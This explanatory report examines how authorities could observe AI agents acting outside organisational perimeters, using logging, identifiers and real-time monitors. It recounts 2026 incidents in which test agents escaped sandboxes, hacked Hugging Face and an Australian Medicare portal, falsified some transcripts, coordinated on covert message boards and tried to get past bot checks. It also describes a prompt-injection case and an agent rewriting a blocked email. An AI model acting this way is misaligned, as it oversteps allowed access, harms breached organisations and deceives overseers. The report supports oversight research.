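# How regulators and security authorities could see what AI agents do outside organisational perimeters

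## AI agents, organisational perimeters and what authorities want to see

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as calling software tools or using websites, with little human direction. For example, a system that compares hotels, logs in to a booking site and pays for a room is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests hotels is not. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) likens language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which act on a user's behalf. Kolt treats January 2025 as a turning point, when OpenAI released Operator, its first agent, which could order groceries and book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

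Agents of this kind do much of their work on systems that belong to someone else. An organisation's perimeter is the boundary around the computers, accounts and networks that it controls and can normally monitor. Outside activity is anything an agent does beyond the perimeter of the organisation or person that runs it, and anything agents do when no organisation manages them. An airline, bank or tax office that an agent deals with has its own perimeter, but it can record only what reaches its own systems.

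Regulators and security authorities both have reasons to want a wider view. Regulators, such as data protection and AI authorities, enforce rules on companies. Security authorities, such as cybersecurity agencies, police forces and intelligence services, deal with threats. Both depend largely on what private parties happen to record.

### Who builds, runs and uses an agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines most of the roles. It treats agency as a matter of degree, based on how far a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals without people specifying how. An image classifier has little agency, and a language model on its own does not count as an agent either. It comes closer when someone adds scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory, planning steps and tool access that let it pursue a goal.

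The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the company that runs the agent and offers it to users. One company often does both, though Microsoft, for example, put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its own products. The user gives the agent its instructions. A compute provider, usually a cloud company, supplies the machines, and the agent uses the websites and software of service providers.

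Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, why and how. They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. An authority could learn that an agent had moved money between two accounts, and on whose behalf, without knowing why the model chose that step. Chan and colleagues propose three ways to obtain visibility: agent identifiers, which mark an action as an agent's; real-time monitoring, which checks actions as they happen; and activity logs, which keep a record for later. They argue that testing before release cannot replace these measures, because users and deployers later connect the same model to new tools and give it new instructions.

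Their case rests partly on harms that nobody close to a single agent would notice. A hiring agent might screen, interview and select candidates for years before its bias became apparent, and perhaps only a comparison of many companies would reveal it. Agents can also start other agents, and in 2024 there was no method for detecting when one had done so. Kolt describes a related problem in economic terms: whoever delegates a task knows less about it than whoever carries it out. Monitoring, the usual remedy, may fail against software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. An authority is further removed from the agent than the user who delegated the task.

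Chan and colleagues nonetheless do not recommend that anyone adopt their measures immediately. They argue that if agents act for people in enough areas of life, records about the agents become records about those people.

### Kinds of outside activity

How much anyone could see depends heavily on who runs the agent. A company may send its own agent into other companies' systems. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. This is the easiest case to monitor, since the bank has security staff, a regulator and good reasons to keep records. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that even here, logging every model call and tool call becomes impractically expensive, and that the data sit with several parties that do not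 share them.

Personal agents work for individuals. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents that work on their own. They can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail, Slack and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reported that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users by mid-November. People who use these products have no security team of their own, so the deployer is the only organisation with a full view of what the agent does.

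Self-hosted agents have no deployer. A user downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain, and runs it at home or on rented cloud servers. Some users may combine components from several suppliers, each of which sees only part of what the agent does.

Criminals and states can take any of these routes, and self-hosting suits them best because it keeps their agents outside any deployer's monitoring. They can also hijack other people's agents. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a 2025 case in which instructions hidden in a web page, a technique called prompt injection, directed Perplexity's Comet agent to its user's banking site to extract the user's credentials. To the bank, such a visit could easily look like the customer's own.

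Developers also test agents in environments meant to be sealed off from the internet, but this isolation sometimes fails. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* reports that OpenAI models breached the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in 2026. In such cases the developer can record what its model did, while the breached company sees an intruder and may not know whose it is.

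### One booking, from user to payment

Suppose a user in the United States asks a Dot to book three nights in a hotel. OpenAI advertises travel arrangements as one of the tasks Dots can do, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A flight would be a harder example, because Delta and United ban agents from making purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

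The instruction goes first to OpenAI, which is both developer and deployer. The Dot can also draw on the user's earlier ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's model then chooses each action in turn, such as searching, opening a page, comparing prices or filling in a form. In other products, the developer and deployer are different companies. If a travel start-up built a booking agent on OpenAI's model, the start-up could see the whole exchange and OpenAI might keep none of it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. Under those terms, OpenAI would have no conversation to give an authority that asked for it a month later.

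The Dot carries out these actions on an isolated virtual machine in the cloud, not on the user's laptop, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*. The server owner can record that the machine ran, how much computing it used and which internet addresses it contacted. These data don't show the purpose of the trip, but Chan and colleagues warn that a compute provider that looked more closely could infer sensitive things about users.

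Next the request reaches the hotel's website, usually through a network company if the site uses one. Many sites use a firm such as Cloudflare to filter incoming traffic. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, each request from its cloud browser carries a cryptographic signature, which the site or its network company can check against a public key that OpenAI publishes. Cloudflare then lists the visitor for the site's owner as "dots, OpenAI". A valid signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT but does not name the user. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes extensions by Visa and Mastercard that also use a tag to mark whether the agent is browsing or paying, and that let a merchant link the agent to a customer.

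All of this helps only if the hotel checks. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, requests from OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent could carry both a signature and a label resembling that of an ordinary Chrome browser, so a site that ignores signatures may take the visitor for a person. A merchant can also fail to recognise the customer. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, warns that every agent visit appears as an anonymous session unless the merchant has a way to recognise the customer behind it. If the Dot signs in with the user's saved password, a feature listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the hotel recognises its customer but may miss the agent.

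Payment adds more parties. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan or fingerprint. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes how the card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the Dot nor the hotel handles the real one. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa's partnership with OpenAI includes card credentials that Visa ties to a specific agent. Mastercard's guide points out that without such a credential, the bank that issued the card cannot tell that an agent made the purchase. The user can follow and stop tasks in an activity view, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

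| Party | What it can record | What its own records cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction, the approval, the tasks in the activity view | What the host, the network company and the hotel stored about the visit |
| Deployer | The instruction, the model's outputs, each action, the account behind them | What other companies' agents were doing on the same site; what the hotel did afterwards |
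| Model provider, if a separate company | Which business customer sent the request; prompts and responses, if it keeps them | Often the end user; the content, where it promised not to keep any |
| Cloud host | Who rents the machine, running time, computing used, addresses contacted | The user's goal; often whether the software was an agent at all |
| Network company | Time, origin, signature and page, across all the sites it protects | The user's instruction; visits to sites that it does not protect |
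| Hotel website | Pages viewed, login, guest details, the booking | The instruction; the alternatives that the agent rejected; whether an unsigned visitor was an agent |
| Card network and card issuer | Amount, merchant, time, cardholder and, with the right credential, the agent | What the agent did before paying; whether the purchase matched the instruction |

The deployer has the most complete view of an agent, since it can in principle see all the agent's inputs and outputs, though Chan and colleagues note that it may choose not to store them out of respect for users' privacy. But it sees only its own agents. A large network company has a thin record of a great many agents. Reconstructing one booking therefore means matching records across companies, which requires a common reference in each record. Verifiable Intent, a protocol from Mastercard and Google that is still at version 0.1,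 is an attempt to do this for purchases. It links the customer's verified identity, the instruction to the agent and the outcome in one tamper-evident record, and lets each party see only the part it needs.

### What authorities ask

Regulators and security authorities would use these records for different purposes. A regulator mostly deals with companies it can name. It can require documents from them and usually wait weeks for an answer, and its inquiry may end in an order or a fine. Some regulators also collect data routinely. Chan and colleagues cite the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, which gathers identifying information on traders above a set size so that it can add up their positions across brokers. A security authority often starts with an intrusion and no suspect. It needs answers within hours, may have powers to search or intercept in secret,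 and aims to stop the attacker. The same log could serve both, but the reasons for giving each of them access differ.

One question is how many agents act in a given sector. Answering it requires only totals, without names or content, but nobody has good totals. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, put automated systems at 57.5% of requests to web content, as Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reported. Agents are the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), but they are far from all of it. Cloudflare's *コンテンツ独立記念日から1年* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, 2026) reports that 52% of requests from crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, served to train AI models in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. More than 36% came from crawlers that mix search, training and use by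 agents, so even Cloudflare's data does not show the agents' share separately.

ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews, and OpenAI now offers Dots on most of its paid plans, but a subscriber need not have created one. The delivery companies DoorDash and Uber reported relatively few orders from agents as of November, according to The Indian Express. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools that edit files, run code or execute transactions rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. A banking or health regulator could not work out from any of these numbers how many agents operate in its field.

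Authorities also want to know who is responsible for a particular action. Answering that takes little data, but the data must identify someone. Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator that receives complaints about an agent running financial scams. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can trace the deployer and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down. In the hotel example, the signature would identify OpenAI, but only OpenAI's account records would identify the user. An identifier does not settle whether the user, the deployer or the developer is legally responsible for the harm.

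Detecting an attack under way is mostly a job for security authorities, who need information quickly and from many organisations. Ten thousand sessions trying stolen passwords on forty hotel sites in an hour are a strong sign of an attack, unlike one visitor mistyping a password, but no single hotel would see the pattern. OpenAI similarly says that some serious risks may become visible only across multiple interactions, whereas its existing safeguards for customers with zero retention evaluate each interaction individually. Technical traces such as times, addresses and signatures are often enough to raise the alarm, and what users typed matters much less at that stage.

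Finding out whether an agent broke a rule takes a great deal of detail about a few events, usually long afterwards. Suppose the hotel guest complains of a cancellation fee that nobody mentioned. An investigator would need the user's instruction, the page as the hotel displayed it, the agent's actions on that page and the summary the user approved, and at least two companies would hold these records between them. Some breaches, such as discrimination in lending or hiring, tend to show only when many decisions are compared. Srikumar and Nguyen observe that when a system flags one of those decisions, a human reviewer who knows the field must still judge whether it was defensible. The records must also still exist when the investigator needs them. Chan and colleagues think logs may need to outlast the agent by a significant time, which is hard to reconcile with contracts under which the model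 provider keeps nothing.

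## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Between March and September 2026, AI agents broke into or probed the systems of companies, universities and governments in several countries. In most known cases, a developer was training or testing the agents and no customer was involved. These cases are still the best evidence of who notices when an agent acts outside its perimeter, how long that takes and how an authority finds out. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems within days, but several incidents from May and June did not become public until September.

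### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended this. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the chronology that Hugging Face later reconstructed. The first action it could recover dates from 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its live users, on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. It counted 17,613 actions by the agents.

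In July 2026 Hugging Face detected, stopped and publicly reported a break-in by an autonomous agent system before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew it had happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI noticed it on 19 July, according to its technical report, and had contacted Hugging Face by 20 July. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

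OpenAI missed or did not act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some OpenAI teams saw such signs as early as May. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so the agents under test evidently ran with weaker checks than the agents OpenAI sells. OpenAI's plan includes better monitoring and alerts, automated checks on the models' written reasoning, and a central process for handling incidents.

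OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models sold in Europe. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that it remains unclear whether the law required the disclosure.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for the nonprofit evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had taken part and about 700 of them had joined the attack, coordinating through a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned. Axios reports that the board carried more than 70,000 messages.

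This is the closest look any outsider has had at one of the incidents, but its limits would matter to a regulator. OpenAI could redact the report, though the investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded an intrusion into an Australian government portal on 19 June and several weeks in which OpenAI's agents had used a public wiki as a message board. Neither was public knowledge at the time.

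Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. An investigator who relies on a developer's activity logs would need to compare them with records the agent could not write to, such as the victim's server records.

### The Australian Medicare statistics portal

In Australia, the developer found the breach, and the government learned of it from an email. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics on things like billing rates and the cost of medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister for government services tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

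An internal OpenAI agent, running without the public models' usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Then, early on 19 June Australian time (still 18 June in the United States, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave), it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI later told the government by email that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings.

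OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity staff found the message in a daily sweep of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began checking whether the vulnerability was real after the weekend. On 15 September the agency reported the breach to the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

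The announcement came 97 days after the breach. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. For another 29, it knew but did not tell the Australian government. The last 14 days went to handling within the government or preparing the announcement. A duty to report quickly could have shortened the 29 days, but not the 54, which depended on how soon OpenAI searched its records. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation.

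The email was also the government's main source at first. It described the flaw, listed what the model had read and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. The government began a forensic investigation, with help from the Signals Directorate, to check that account. It also set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents.

### OpenAI's search through its own records

The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI reviewed old records after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Arent's notes on a talk by two OpenAI researchers, the review covered more than 7 billion agent trajectories, each the step-by-step record of one run. It used more than 3 million hours of GPU time, equivalent to about 340 GPUs running continuously for a year. OpenAI needed AI models to read the records because there were too many for staff to read.

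The search then grew. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The company is working through roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, which it expects to take months. It says the Hugging Face case is still the most severe it has identified.

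Some of the other cases were mild. OpenAI disclosed that its models had read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, by unintended routes. The models had also used a developer's credentials, which they found online, to collect public data at the Census Bureau. OpenAI reported no access to non-public SEC information and no changes to SEC systems, according to Outlook India's *OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up At Govt Sites*. The total of 100 therefore counts the organisations that OpenAI thought it should inform, most of which suffered nothing like the attack on Hugging Face.

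OpenAI had kept enough detail for the review to find one intrusion into one portal almost eight weeks after it happened, which few website owners could have done. But nobody searched the records during those weeks. If a regulator had asked OpenAI in early July whether its agents had entered any government system, OpenAI could not have answered correctly, even though the evidence was on its own servers. Stored activity logs are of little use to an authority unless somebody also searches them, and searching at this scale takes substantial resources.

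Outsiders also cannot easily check how thorough the search has been. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a Reuters report in which four people familiar with the matter say that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation of the wiki activity. An OpenAI spokesperson said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false, and no public evidence settles the dispute.

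### Tests of Google's and Anthropic's models

Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The public might not have heard of the case otherwise.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic itself disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their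 surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model.

These tests also show that when an outside lab runs a test, it may hold more detailed records of what the model did than the developer does. An authority investigating such an incident would have to approach the lab as well as the developer.

### What outsiders found in public traces

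Researchers without access to any developer's records discovered much of the rest. On 4 September, one group reported that between 24 May and 22 June a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it to trade answers to a timed test. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* adds that OpenAI had kept the matter quiet for months while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

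Other people then looked for more agent activity. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the group's data to an AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents had used. Within hours, the search found sites that the original report had not mentioned. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Swarmchasers, an online group that includes Wiedermann-Möller, has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. Reuters compared the findings of six investigators or groups and could not verify each claim, but everyone it spoke to put the number of further sites above 10.

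Many of the sites were obscure, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up for a high school class in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Owners of such sites seldom monitor their traffic and may have taken the messages for spam.

The nonprofit research lab Transluce searched more systematically. Its study, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), examined urlquery.net, a public security service that opens any web address a visitor submits and publishes a report of what happened. Agents had used the service to open pages for them, and the reports stayed online. The researchers collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They found good evidence of agent activity from 6 March, about two months before the earliest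 incident known at the time, and weaker evidence from November 2025. The most recent activity was on 16 September, a week before they published.

The agents had also tried to hack three sites that held data they wanted: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the public data site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. All three attempts appear to have failed. None of the agents was working on a cybersecurity task; they were trying to answer ordinary questions and turned to hacking when simpler methods did not work.

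The Australian finding is in tension with the government's account. Albanese named the institute as one of three further sites that OpenAI's agents might have contacted, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the interactions appeared "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. That may be true of what the agents obtained, but it does not cover what they tried to do, and a security authority would want to know both.

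A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reported two more failed attempts. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on civil rights in schools, including a crude attempt to hack it. On 28 May and 9 June, agents sent 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, apparently to find divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them carried attack code. The evidence came largely from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to fetch pages. A department visited through an archive would probably see the archive in its logs, not the agent.

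Transluce informed the Department of Education on 25 September and the Canadian government on 28 September. The department said it had observed no impact on its services. Canada's cyber security centre said the next day that it knew of suspicious activity and saw no sign of a compromise, according to RTVI's *Канадский госсайт пытались взломать ИИ-агенты*. The centre added that public government sites regularly receive automated and potentially malicious requests. Thirteen failed probes look much like this routine traffic, which probably explains why nobody raised an alarm in May or June.

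Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, spent 48 hours on the same question using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents reached pre-production systems, where organisations test changes before release, at the Australian institute and elsewhere. As far as the investigators know, the data there was already public. They also found searches for exposed files and attempts to create accounts with outside services. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) gives the firm's count of 55 websites between March and 20 September, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic.

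### The limits of public traces

Both groups acknowledge gaps in their evidence. Cable and colleagues saw only scans that the security service had published, so they cannot rule out that other attempts succeeded through private scans or by routes that did not involve the service. Majid and colleagues report that some of the agents' tactics erased records or made them inaccessible. From public information alone, they cannot rule out that the agents accessed sensitive data. When this kind of search finds no successful attempts, it therefore shows only that the agents left no visible sign of success in the places searched.

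Public traces also seldom show whose agent left them. Investigators matched unusual strings of text, similar usernames and identical obscure questions, such as queries about cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced internet addresses to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The evidence is stronger in the Department of Education case, where more than 10,000 of the requests included a tag beginning with "oai". Of those, 99.6% fitted a single question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well models find information on the web. But the tag is only text that the sender chose to add, and other developers can run the same benchmark.

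Similar tactics are weaker evidence still, because models from several developers behave similarly. A report listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes MiniMax models, Grok 4.5 and GLM models trying to get past bot checks and register with the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. There is no evidence that they succeeded. Cable and colleagues link the Australian and Data USA attempts to a swarm that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, but do not confidently attribute the Canadian requests to OpenAI.

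The traces also do not show why an agent did something. In the 40 seconds before the attempt on the Department of Education site, the agents sent a series of odd requests. Cable and colleagues could not determine the purpose of these requests without the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI could look up if the agents were its own. Even with complete public evidence of the requests, a regulator would need the developer's records to decide whether an agent was probing a site or making mistakes.

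### Delays and first observers

The table shows the cases where the delay is known. The delay runs from the first known action against the target to the first known warning, or to the first public account if no warning is known.

| Case | First known action | First known observer | How the victim, an authority or the public found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Victim | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access on 13 July | 2 days |
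| Medicare portal | 19 June | Developer, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed a public inbox on 10 September | 83 days |
| Department of Education | 17 June | Researchers | Transluce told the department on 25 September | 100 days |
| German-language wiki | 24 May | Developer | Researchers and Reuters published on 4 September | 103 days |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | Researchers | Transluce told the government on 28 September | 123 days |
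| Gemini and three companies | Not public | Google or the outside lab | Google confirmed it when the press asked | Nearly two months |

The victim noticed quickly in only one of the six cases, an attack of more than 17,000 actions on a technology company with its own security staff. Detection took longer when the agent was less conspicuous and the target's monitoring was weaker. No regulator or security authority noticed an agent through its own monitoring. They learned of the incidents from the developer, a nonprofit or the news.

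These delays also cover only incidents that someone eventually reported. An incident that is still undiscovered has a longer delay than any in the table, so the true average is higher by an unknown amount.

### Why the known cases are a minimum

Most of the agents in these cases belonged to developers that were training or testing them. A developer knows an unusual amount about such agents because it sets the task, usually runs the machines and keeps the transcripts, and has no customer whose privacy might require deleting them. That is how OpenAI could find a June intrusion in August. Customers' agents may leave far fewer records, especially if they run under zero-retention contracts or on people's own machines. If agents of these kinds had entered the Medicare portal, quite possibly nobody would know.

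The count of known incidents is therefore a lower bound, but it cannot show how often customers' agents do such things. Agents go through billions of test and training runs, many on tasks that are hard to complete by ordinary means, and these give them more occasions to misbehave than customers' tasks such as booking a hotel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also lacked the guardrails of OpenAI's products. Customers' agents may break into other systems less often than test agents, even though their break-ins are harder to find.

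The record is also skewed towards OpenAI, which is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations. Outside investigators also began with the names and phrases of a swarm that turned out to be OpenAI's. A developer that has searched less will have fewer incidents to disclose, so a short list is weak evidence of good behaviour. Two reports that volunteers published through Transluce in October, on searches of historical newspapers and on an agent answering a question about a jazz recording, list the model and operator as unknown, so investigators have traces of those agents but do not know which company to ask for the transcripts.

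## Records kept by the companies that run agents

When an investigator knows which company ran an agent, that company's records are usually the fullest account of what the agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Chan and colleagues would also log changes to the agent's memory, its running time and the computing power it has used.

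### One logged run

The last three rows of the table come from an invented teaching example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), in which a firm's agent reads a folder of case documents, summarises it and emails documents to outside lawyers. The earlier rows are hypothetical additions that show the start of the run.

| Time | Who writes the record | Record | What an investigator learns |
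|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01:02 | Agent | User "alvarez" asks for a summary of the folder and for the contract to go to outside counsel | Who gave the instruction, and its wording |
| 10:01:05 | Agent | Reasoning: read the folder, delegate the summary, then send the contract | The plan, as the model wrote it |
| 10:01:07 | Agent | Tool call: open the folder, with its name | Which data the agent asked for |
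| 10:01:08 | Agent | Result: twelve files | Which data it received |
| 10:01:10 | Agent | Starts a sub-agent to write the summary, with an identifier for each of the two | That a second agent is at work, and which agent started it |
| 10:01:55 | Sub-agent | Returns the summary | What the second agent produced |
| 10:02:11 | Authorization server | Grant g-5531: alvarez approves this recipient and this attachment | That a signed-in person approved the email before it left |
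| 10:02:14 | Agent | Tool call tx-19: send email, with recipient, attachment fingerprint and grant number | What the agent did, and on what authority |
| 10:02:15 | Mail gateway | Delivery to the same recipient, with a matching fingerprint | That the email really went out |

The details in each row matter more than the number of rows. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database query but omits the query's text and the data that came back. The log shows that a query ran, but nobody could reconstruct the action from it. The attachment's fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that changes if the file changes, so the firm can later prove which document it sent without keeping another copy. Without the two identifiers in the fifth row, an investigator would see that a summary appeared but not which agent had asked for it.

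Logs also tend to omit failed attempts. Nian and colleagues imagine a policy check blocking an agent's first email, after which the agent rewrites the message and obtains a person's approval. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way round the rule. They report that current tools seldom record retries, approvals and hand-offs between agents as separate events.

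In Zhao's example, the firm claims that a person approves every external email. Two days later the agent sends another one, tx-23, to a press address. The agent's log shows that alvarez clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorization server has no grant for the email. The firm's policy requires a grant, so its claim is false if the server's log is complete. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation as approval.

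Most companies do not keep logs to answer such questions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that traces mainly help developers reproduce failures. A booking log may record the call to the travel site but not whether the traveller saw the final fare or the cancellation terms.

### Checks during a run and logs for afterwards

Real-time monitoring can stop an action before it takes effect. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes a harmful message at once, without storing the chat history. Real-time monitoring suits clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use or how much it may spend. A deployer can also pause a suspicious action until the user confirms it, much as banks hold unusual payments.

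Nian and colleagues describe one such system, Aegis, which sits between the model and its tools. It reads the contents of each tool call and allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to choose an action. Aegis also writes a signed record of every call, but a deployer could keep the checks and discard the records.

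A real-time check catches only what somebody can recognise at that moment. A log cannot stop an agent, but investigators can search it later for things that nobody had thought to look for during the run. In the Medicare case, no check stopped the agent in June, but OpenAI had found the breach by August using the stored record.

### What logging and checking cost

A rough calculation for the bank in Srikumar and Nguyen's example suggests that storage would be the smallest part of the cost. Suppose the bank's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, each with 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, which average about four characters in English. Suppose also that model computing costs $1 per run, storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month, and a reviewer earns $40 an hour and needs five minutes per alert. These figures are assumptions chosen for round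 numbers, while the checking overheads and the false-alarm rate come from published results.

| Item | Volume | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 10,000 runs a day | $300,000 |
| Six months of logs, new text only | 730 gigabytes | $15 |
| Six months of logs, with the full input to every model call | 18.7 terabytes | $370 |
| Automated checks at 1% of model computing | All runs | $3,000 |
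| Automated checks at 23% of model computing | All runs | $69,000 |
| Human review of false alarms at 1.2% of tool calls | 6,000 alerts a day | $600,000 |

The two storage figures differ because a model processes the whole conversation again at every step, so a system that saves each input in full stores the early steps up to 50 times. Screenshots and a service that indexes the logs for quick searching would add more. A deployer with a million runs a day would need a hundred times the space, up to about 1.9 petabytes, which would still cost only about $37,000 a month.

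The two rates for automated checks come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's outputs. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the classifiers' overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what that check flags. Checks on long sequences of actions may need more compute. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Fixed rules examine each pending action and the steps before it, and only suspicious cases go to a language model. Reading stored logs with AI also takes little compute at this scale. OpenAI's review of its old records works out at roughly 1.5 seconds of GPU time per run. At that rate, a day of the bank's runs would take about four GPU hours.

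The largest figure in the table is the least certain, because the 1.2% rate rests on six false alarms in a small test. A bank would tune its rules to lower the rate, but even a tenth of it would produce 600 false alarms a day, enough to occupy six full-time reviewers.

### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

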